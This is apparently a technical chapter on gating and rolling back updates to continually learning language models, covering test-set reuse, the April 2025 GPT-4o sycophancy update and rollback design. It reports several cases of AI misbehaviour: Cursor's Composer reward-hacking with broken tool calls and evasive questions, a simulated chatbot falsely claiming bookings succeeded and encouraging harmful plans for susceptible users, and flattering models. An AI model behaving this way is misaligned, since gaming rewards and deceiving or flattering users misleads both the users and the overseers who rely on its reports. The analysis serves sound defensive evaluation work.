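Some developers may want a limit on the chance of ever shipping a bad update. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a gate that gives this guarantee. The name comes from an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The k-th candidate to reach the test must pass at level

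α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

These levels add up to at most 0.05 no matter how many candidates are tested, so the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. The first candidate is tested at a level of 0.025, the tenth at about 0.00045 and the hundredth at about 0.000005.

The tests become stricter quickly, but the number of items they need grows slowly. If 5% of items flip, a single test at the 5% level needs about 3,100 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. The hundredth candidate needs about 13,800, and the last of a year's 1,750 candidates needs about 20,000. The bigger problem is that every test needs fresh items. Testing one candidate every five hours would take about 66,000 new items a day around the hundredth candidate.

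If the developer keeps the test size fixed, the gate eventually stops accepting updates. Wu and colleagues calculate that with at most 512 observations, their test detects a sizeable gain 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth candidate. They also prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of updates the gate will ever accept is finite.

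In their simulations, the lifetime allowance reduced both errors and progress. Across four settings, each with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the allowance accepted at least one update that was not an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for ordinary tests at the 5% level. But the allowance led to worse final results in all four settings, and its tests used more data. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that had no effect. The ordinary tests accepted a harmful update in at most one of the 2,000 runs in each setting.

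A lifetime guarantee therefore seems like a poor use of test items for small changes in coding quality. It makes more sense for a short list of severe failures, where even one bad release a year is too many.

Newer work applies these ideas to language-model agents. In a revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues describe Sengupta's *Self-evolving agents with anytime-valid certificates* (2026), which combines a fixed error allowance with tests that developers can check at any time. Sengupta does not prove that the whole system stays safe when its own updates change the data it receives. The same problem arises in live learning, because each new checkpoint changes what users ask and how they react.

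### How a test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased estimate only for candidates that did not depend on it. Suppose 50 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent. On a test set of 2,000 items, if each candidate's answers flip between right and wrong on 5% of items relative to the incumbent's, chance alone typically makes the best candidate look about 1.1 points better. A developer who ships that candidate has selected it for luck on those items, and if training continues from its weights, the next candidate builds on that choice.

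The problem is worse when someone uses the scores to decide what to try next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a study with scientists at the FDA, simulated such a developer. The first model was already the best possible, so every change could only make it worse. The developer adjusted coefficients that had no real effect on the outcome, and whenever the test approved a change, continued in the same direction. After 50 changes tested on the same 100 items, the developer had approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that ranking accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. (This measure is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

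The test set probably wears out more slowly in live learning, because the training signal comes from users, not the test items. The test set still affects the model each time the gate determines which weights the trainer continues from. It affects the model much more if engineers look at the scores and then adjust the reward.

### Making one test set last

The simplest defence is to tell the developer less. If the gate reports only whether a candidate passed, each test reveals a single bit. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, used this to calculate how large a reusable test set must be. If a developer's next step depends only on earlier pass or fail results, H tests can produce at most 2^H different histories. To estimate a model's accuracy to within ε, with a chance δ of error over all H tests, the developer needs

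n = [H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

items. For 32 updates and δ = 0.0001, that is 6,279 items at a tolerance of five points and 156,955 at one point. Collecting a fresh set for each update would take about 2 million items at one point. The formula was designed for about one update a day, so 32 updates lasted a month. At 4.8 a day they last less than a week, and a month's supply would need about 545,000 items.

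The number of test items needed falls sharply when updates change few answers. If a candidate changes at most 10% of predictions, Renggli and colleagues need about 67,000 items to compare it with the incumbent to within one point over 32 updates. Only the items with changed answers need labels, which is about 2,188 labels per update. They estimated that one person could do this labelling in three hours, at five seconds per label.

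That method works for classifying short messages, where two answers are either the same or different. Language models rarely give the same long answer twice, so almost every item would count as changed unless a program can check the result. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 180 hours to label 2,188 answers.

Feng and colleagues also report only pass or fail, but they make better use of the error allowance by moving a passing candidate's share to the candidates that follow. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 items, a standard correction approved two updates on average. Recycling the allowance raised this to 4.5, and also accounting for how similar the models were raised it to 5. The best method approved 5.5, but it requires the developer to write down in advance exactly how future updates will be trained. A developer could do this for a live training recipe, but the method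 also has to calculate what the planned updates would have been, which is hard if the data depend on which checkpoint was in service.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for machine-learning competitions that releases a new score only when it is clearly the best so far. Let R be the lowest error rate so far and η a step size. The organiser measures the new model's error rate on the test set. If it is below R − η, the organiser publishes it and makes it the new R. Otherwise they repeat the old R. Since R falls by more than η each time, it can fall at most 1/η times, so participants learn little about the test items even after many attempts.

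With a suitable step size, the published best score is wrong by at most about

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

after k submissions on n items, ignoring constants. An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by about √(k/n), because a participant can submit random answers, keep the ones that happened to score well and combine them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt ran this attack on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard reported a large improvement for what was still guesswork, while the Ladder's error stayed small. When they reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder's rankings were very close to the original ones, so honest participants lost little.

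The Ladder's guarantee is too coarse for frequent small updates. On 4,000 items, the bound requires a step size of roughly n^(−1/3), or about six points, and a typical live update changes performance by far less. Blum and Hardt also offer a more practical version without a fixed step, which publishes a gain if it exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models, but they describe this test as a rule of thumb. The Ladder seems better suited to deciding when to adopt a new reference version, which should happen only after a clear gain. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts M, roughly as M/ε³. Several teams that each run their own Ladder on one test set would make its results unreliable sooner for the same reason.

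The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, belongs to a family of methods that add random noise to results, so that a developer cannot learn much about individual items. This allows more detailed feedback than pass or fail. Feng and colleagues report that such methods need test sets too large for many uses, or a great deal of noise. For an earlier efficient algorithm by the same group, Blum and Hardt quote an error of about

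k^(1/5) × (log k)^(3/5) / n^(2/5).

In a competition, this guarantee is weaker than the Ladder's once k exceeds n^(1/3), which is about 16 submissions on 4,000 items.

### Replacing the items

The most reliable remedy is to replace the test items before repeated use makes them unreliable. Renggli and colleagues built an alarm that goes off when a set has reached its planned number of uses, after which the set can become ordinary development data. They also describe a schedule that needs fewer items when passes are rare, in which the developer replaces the set after every pass. Until an update passes, the developer learns only that each one failed, so 32 tests need about 63,000 items at a one-point tolerance instead of 157,000. That schedule suits the reference version, which should rarely change, but a gate that passes several updates a day would need several new test sets a day.

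Wu and colleagues show that testing on fresh items can reveal a false gain. They trained an image classifier and tried two successive updates, choosing each candidate on one set of images and confirming it on another. The first candidate gained about 12 points on both sets. The second appeared to gain 0.43 points on the set used to choose it. On 25,000 draws from the confirmation set, it corrected 401 of the current model's errors but introduced 405 new ones, so the gate kept the current model.

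A developer of a live product can collect fresh requests every hour, but reliable judgements of the answers are scarce. Automatic tests can supply them cheaply for coding tasks. It makes sense to use fresh, machine-checked items for the comparison with the incumbent in every cycle, and to reserve a private, human-graded set for the less frequent comparison with the reference version. The private set should stay useful much longer if the team that tunes the reward sees only a pass or fail result from it.

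## Updates that pass every check and are still worse

A larger test set or a longer canary makes a gate's measurements more reliable, but if the gate measures the wrong thing, the developer only becomes more confident in a bad update. The best-documented example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It passed OpenAI's checks, but the company started withdrawing it four days after the release began.

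### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a person's earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the update was at least partly learned from deployment.

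Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.74. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.60. The order reverses when the main reward's weight falls below 70%, so several modest changes could seem harmless until one takes the weight past that point.

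The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees, reports that engineers made many candidates, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

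OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a vibe check. Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a warning about this fault before it released the update.

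No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well.

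The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was praising users absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults. The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

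The rollback did not remove the whole problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was itself too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Because GG was already too flattering, a test that compared HH only with GG would have understated how flattering the model had become.

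### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measure or a tester's impression. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, try some updates on volunteers first and publish fuller release notes.

OpenAI did add the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update and added new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The *Addendum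 to GPT-5 System Card* reports that unsatisfactory answers to distressed people fell by 65–80%. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff may use it.

OpenAI now measures flattery before and after release, but the evidence that flattery can stop a release is weaker. OpenAI publishes the scores without a pass mark, and the blocking evaluation for Astra is listed among protections against harmful cyber actions, so it may not cover flattery. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to return daily.

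### When training and the gate use the same signal

OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings during training and then used thumbs ratings in the A/B test that helped decide the launch. Write a user's approval of an answer as

A = Q + X,

where Q is the part that the answer deserves and X is everything else that pleases people, such as flattery. Training raises A by whichever route is easier. The A/B test then confirms that A has risen, which the training had already made likely, and gives almost no information about whether Q or X rose. A larger trial would measure A more precisely and still not separate the two.

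Meta had a similar problem with the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions built between January 2024 and April 2025. The team trained reward models to predict which answers people would prefer, then used these reward models both to train new versions and to evaluate them offline. In successful versions, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's between 50% and 65% of the time. For version 12, the figure on users' conversations was 70.7%. Yet in a seven-day A/B test, which typically gave each arm 10% of traffic, usage fell by 2.9% and the share of days on which people used the product barely changed.

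An earlier warning sign was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign that the model is exploiting the reward. The rule is sensible, though it seems to rest mainly on one failure. The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because it measured what people did, while the training reward came mostly from a model's prediction of what annotators would prefer. But if people use a flattering chatbot more, as they did with HH, a test that measures usage will favour it.

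Researchers disagree about how strongly people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of people's choices between responses. In Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries, the gap was 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement arose when the user was right.

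This counts against the idea that people generally want flattery, but OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. When users made moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid, preferences in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from people judging answers to their own questions, so they probably resemble the Arena votes more. Training also applies a weak preference repeatedly, which can turn it into a strong habit.

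Replacing users with an AI judge does not reliably solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and against matching instructions that played them down. Emphasising these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement, although the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. They also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. An offline suite that runs without profiles or saved memories would miss this added sycophancy.

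### Reward hacks at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer learned to raise its reward without serving users better. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt receives no penalty. Training made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and nothing discouraged the broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

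The second hack was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which users want when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking a question. A well-balanced reward would be higher for editing than for asking once the model was fairly sure of the edit, much as Tab's reward is higher for showing a suggestion than for withholding it once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward prevented this, and editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. The team caught the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

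In both cases the model raised its average reward by keeping its likely failures from being scored. A gate can check for this by comparing the share of sessions that produce no reward, or no edit, under the candidate and the incumbent. If the candidate's share is higher, the average reward of the remaining sessions is not a fair comparison.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

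The GPT-4o case only partly supports this argument. Users did expose the flattery within two days of the full release, but through public complaints, after trial users' ratings had helped to get the update released. The argument works for faults that annoy people, such as a coding assistant that never edits the code, but flattery pleases people when they give their rating. The definition doesn't help either, because the gate has to test whether the reward captures what users want. Even at Cursor, the team found the second hack by watching a measure of its own, and does not mention user complaints.

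Other faults are invisible to users when they give feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see that, so the chatbot learned to get good ratings by claiming that the booking had succeeded. Coding agents could do something similar, such as reporting results for tests they never ran.

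### Harm to a small group of users

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to be safe. In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful choice. The others rewarded sound advice. In each round, another language model rated the chatbot's answers as the user would, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings.

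Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training set, reduced the harm only a little and made some models look better on the tests. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking.

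The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios were unrealistic. The result still matters for gating because the model could get the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently, and any training on mixed feedback creates the same incentive.

A subgroup effect of this kind nearly disappears in an average. If 2% of users go from no harmful replies to 50%, and nothing changes for the other 98%, the overall rate rises by

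0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point.

A gate that accepts any loss below two points will pass this update, and more data makes this more certain. The judge's errors also make the rise hard to detect. If an AI judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, the flagged share rises from 3% to about 4%, and the developer would need about 5,300 replies from separate users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Within the susceptible group, the flagged share rises from 3% to over 50%, which the developer could detect with about ten people in each arm.

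The developer rarely knows who those people are, but can count flagged replies per user. With 10,000 users and 50 replies each, the judge's errors give a typical user one or two flagged replies under the incumbent, and almost nobody reaches ten. Under the candidate, nearly all of the 200 susceptible users reach ten, although the average moves by one point. The developer can also run a paired test offline by sending the same request with different user profiles and comparing the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 test messages for 953 invented personas that could be a starting point.

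A breakdown by group needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the user's opinion. In the simulation, the harmed users were the ones giving the misleading thumbs-up, so breaking down the thumbs ratings by group would show approval rising in the group that the update was hurting.

The groups can be very small. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A canary of 10,000 users would include about seven of them. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show that any particular update caused the harm, or that the model treated those people differently from others, but they do suggest that an average over 800 million weekly users is a poor way to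 detect such harm.

### Harms that take weeks

Some harms don't appear in a single conversation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because heavy use harms people, or because unhappy people use it more. Either way, an update that makes users worse off could pass a week-long A/B test that counts more use as success.

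A holdback group can separate these explanations for the developer's own updates. The developer chooses users at random, as for a control arm, but keeps them on an older version for weeks or months. Any lasting difference in well-being or in the quality of people's work comes from the updates or from chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest monitoring continually learning systems with broad indicators, similar to those regulators use to find side effects after a drug goes on sale. A holdback group would allow a fair comparison on such indicators.

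When an update ships every five hours, a month-long holdback cannot identify which of the 144 updates caused the damage, and the result arrives after all of them have shipped. Starting a new small holdback group each week would narrow the search to about 34 updates, but the developer would have to keep several old versions running. The old version also becomes outdated, so the holdback users may fall behind for reasons unrelated to the updates' safety.

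Rare harms remain hard to detect even with a large group. If an update raised the share of users in crisis from 0.07% to 0.10%, the developer would need about 148,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is feasible for ChatGPT but not for most products. Keeping people on an old version is also hard to justify once its faults are known, so the developer needs a rule for ending the holdback early.

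Users who leave can also make a worse update look better. Nie and colleagues define engagement depth as the average use among people who used the product at all. Suppose half the users spend 2 minutes a week on it and half spend 30, an average of 16. If an update drives away all the light users, depth rises to 30. Meta's team therefore reads depth together with a second measure that counts the people who stopped. A holdback analysis also has to include people who quit after a bad experience, which may mean surveying people who no longer use the product.

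### The goblins

Other faults grow too slowly to show up in any single comparison. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread through several generations of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. An investigation found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming at the time, and no evaluation had failed.

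By GPT-5.4, staff and users were noticing many more mentions of these creatures. OpenAI traced them to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. Northeastern Global News (2026), citing OpenAI, reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881.4% between December and March, or roughly fortyfold.

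The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that did not. The habit also grew in answers written without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as training examples, which strengthened the habit. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to that model's coding product to suppress mentions of the creatures.

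This reward came from OpenAI's own design, not from users, and stray mentions of goblins are harmless. The same process could spread something worse, such as a habit of overstating certainty. A test that takes fairly little compute would have caught the goblins earlier. The developer runs the candidate and the reference version on the same prompts, counts every word and phrase, and lists those whose frequency has changed most, separately for each personality or product. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which words to look for. Nie and colleagues apply a similar check before training, comparing features such as length, emoji and stock phrases between preferred and rejected answers, so that they can correct a reward that favours a verbal habit before the model picks it up.

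### What the gate needs

A gate needs at least one measure that training never uses. For a coding product, the developer might train on accepted edits and reserve for the gate a human-graded sample, or a record of whether the code still worked a month later. The measures in Cursor's published A/B test, lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, probably overlap with Composer's reward, which makes the reported gains weaker evidence of improvement than they seem.

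It is hard to keep a measure separate from training, because the obvious way to fix a fault that a test exposes is to train against that test. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training, used the score as a reward, and then reported low sycophancy in its evaluations. The improvement may well be real, especially since it also appeared in live traffic, but OpenAI does not state whether it used the same grader for training and evaluation. A developer in this position should build a second test with different prompts and graders before relying on the result.

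Human testers are another separate signal, provided that their objections can stop a release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the episode, Willison (2025) argues that the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. That is easy to see in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well, and a team that acted on every vague doubt would release very little.

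The decision rule from the start of this reference can help weigh such doubts. Imagine 100 candidates that all raised approval in an A/B test, ten of them by flattery. Suppose testers object to six of those ten and to nine of the 90 good ones. Six of the 15 candidates with objections are bad, or 40%. Under the earlier 10% limit, which assumed that a bad release does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, all 15 should wait. Of the other 85, four are bad, just under 5%, and those 85 can ship. The testers' veto is worth having in this example even though most of their objections are wrong.

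In practice the objection should hold the update by default, and anyone who overrides it should have to give a reason in writing.

Behaviour tests, like canaries, need pass marks fixed in advance. A sycophancy test must also penalise unwarranted disagreement, since a model can avoid flattery by disagreeing with everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first judge whether the user's claim is valid, then record strong disagreement with a valid claim as a separate error. Their grader matched expert judgements on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples, so the earlier caution about blocking a release on a model grader's scores alone still applies.

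## Version rollback and what it cannot undo

Some bad updates will pass any gate, so a developer also needs a way to return to an earlier version that has already served users. How well rollback works depends on what the developer kept and how long the bad version was in service.

### What to store

Restoring a version's weights is not enough to restore its behaviour. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), which describes a language model with memories and skills stored outside its weights, notes that going back to an older set of memories leaves every training update in place. To restore the old behaviour, the developer also needs the same weights, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same settings for generating answers. The table lists what the developer of a model that learns during deployment would need to keep.

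| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) | The developer may load the wrong checkpoint or a damaged one |
| Tokenizer | The old weights take the new token numbers for different words |
| System prompt and tool definitions | The old weights get instructions that someone wrote for their successor |
| Serving settings, such as temperature, stopping rules and number format | Answers differ even though the weights match |
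| Filters on requests and answers | A filter tuned to the newer version may miss the older version's faults |
| Snapshot of memories and search index | The old version looks up notes that its successor wrote |
| Optimizer state | Training cannot resume where it left off |
| Parent version, training data and reward code | Nobody can tell which later versions inherited a fault |

The optimizer state is probably the largest item for any single version. During training, the optimizer keeps running averages for each weight and uses them to choose the next step. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a paper on a small decision-making model, puts this at two full-precision numbers per weight. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, that would be about 8.3 terabytes if training changed every weight, compared with about one terabyte for the weights at one byte each. If a developer restores the weights but keeps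 the newer averages, the first few training steps will still lean towards the removed update.

A rollback also needs to restore the gate's own records. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), after the software restored an earlier version of a robot skill, the record of the skill's best past score could still refer to the removed version, so the gate might compare later candidates against the wrong standard.

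Each checkpoint also needs a link to its parent and its data. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a research project in which every promoted checkpoint has a hash record, and further training cannot begin until the software has found the exact source checkpoint and its test results. Training also cannot continue from a checkpoint that has lost too many of its earlier skills. Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies also log why each change happened, who approved it and how it affected later behaviour.

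### Making the switch

Many serving systems let programs call a model by an alias, a fixed name such as "production" that points to one checkpoint. To roll back, the developer points the alias at an earlier checkpoint.

Changing the alias takes moments, but the servers must also load the old weights into memory. At one gigabyte a second, a server takes about 17 minutes to read a terabyte. If the developer takes a tenth of the servers out of service at a time, reloading the whole fleet takes nearly three hours, more than half of a five-hour training cycle. A warm standby, a group of servers that keep the earlier version loaded, removes this wait for as much traffic as those servers can handle. A full-sized standby would double the hardware, so a small one that takes the riskiest requests first may be more practical.

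Requests in progress also slow the switch. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning software with the same problem, where new weights arrive while machines are still generating answers. The operator can abort a request, leave it in place while the weights change, or pull it back and resume it on the new weights. In a product, aborting an agent's task loses the user's work, but letting it finish can keep the faulty version running for hours. The developer should stop the agent for a safety fault, but can usually let it finish if the fault is an irritating style.

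Servers also save partial computations for long conversations so that they don't have to process the whole text again at every turn. These computations are valid only for the weights that produced them, so after a rollback the servers have to recompute every open conversation. A standby sized for normal traffic may therefore be too small for the first few minutes.

After a rollback, the developer has to confirm that the servers hold the right weights. *Miles v0.1* describes an optional check that fills a machine's memory with random values before the first transfer of weights, then compares the result with the trainer's copy. Any part that the transfer missed still contains random values, so it is easy to find. The check runs only once, at the start of training, but a developer could adapt it for servers about to rejoin.

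Restoring the old version can take less time than testing it against the current product. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

A developer can also make the change itself easy to reverse. *this-that-model-1.0* describes shipping the original weights θ₀, the total change Δ and a single number λ, so that the weights in service are

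θ(λ) = θ₀ + λΔ.

Setting λ to 0 restores the original exactly, and a value between 0 and 1 reverses part of the change. Partial reversal is less useful because it produces an untested model between two tested ones, and that model must go through the gate itself.

### Rolling back, retraining or raising an alert

When quality falls after an update, the update may not be the cause. The most useful test is to run the previous version on today's requests. If the previous version does clearly better, the update probably caused the drop and rolling back will help. If both do badly, the requests or the servers have probably changed, and the developer has to retrain on recent data or repair the servers. If there is too little evidence to tell, the developer can raise an alert, which means keeping the current version, holding further updates and asking people to investigate.

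*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* turns these choices into rules for ordinary prediction models whose data drift over time. The system retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A detector has signalled a change in the data.
2. At least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

If the detector signals a change but either of the other conditions fails, the system logs an alert and keeps the current model. A retrained model first answers 20% of requests and then all of them, while the old model stays loaded. The system rolls back if the new model performs worse than the old one by more than a margin, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives data that look corrupted. It also rolls back if correct answers arrive too late to judge the new model.

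The cause of the rollback determines how soon retraining can resume. If corrupted data caused it, the system does not retrain until the inputs have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a long pause has expired. If a poor model caused it, the pause is shorter, and the system can end it early if accuracy collapses.

The paper tested these rules on 13 streams of tabular data with a simulated canary. The results did not support its hypothesis that the full framework would do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere. When a retrain counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary and the rollback improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have beaten the old one. On four streams the framework beat the three main alternatives, but only when a retrain counted as at least 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream,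 and not so many that leaving the model alone was better.

Rollback did not help even on a stream designed to show its value. The researchers corrupted the data subtly enough to escape the first check. In 22 of 30 runs, the framework rolled back poor models after the corruption began. Overall, it got about 56% of predictions right, compared with about 61% for a policy that retrained at every detected change and deployed the result at once.

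The different pauses did better on a stream the researchers built afterwards to test them. In all 30 runs, the framework's pause ended before a real change arrived, while a variant with one fixed pause was still barred from retraining when the change came. The researchers treat this only as proof that the difference can matter. Their case for alerts is untested, because they did not compare the framework with and without them.

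These results are evidence against using rollback for every small loss. Rollback did worst when retraining added little work, as in live learning, where another candidate arrives within hours anyway. However, the paper counts every wrong prediction as equally harmful. A model that deletes a customer's database does harm that a few more correct answers cannot offset. Rollback makes more sense for severe faults, while the next update may be a better remedy for a slight fall in quality.

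### When the old version has gone stale

Rollback also works only if the earlier version is still good. Qin and colleagues note that reverting ordinary software restores a known-good state, whereas an older model may no longer perform well if its environment has changed. A coding model from last month, for example, may not know a library's new commands.

Agreement with an outdated model is also a poor test of its replacement. If the right answers have reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the old one on almost every case, so a rule that rolls back on high disagreement would reject it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* instead checks whether the new model gives the same answer to everything while the old one's answers still vary. It also warns that in areas such as credit and healthcare, an automatic rollback could silently restore a model whose known defects were the reason for retraining.

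The best version to roll back to is usually the latest one that predates the fault, passed the full test suite and still performs acceptably on this week's requests. The developer can check the last condition in advance by running the standby version on a small sample of current traffic. Sometimes no version meets all three conditions, as when OpenAI went back to a GPT-4o version that was itself too flattering. The developer must then choose the least harmful version and add temporary protection, such as a changed system prompt.

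### Gating and rollback on a simulated robot

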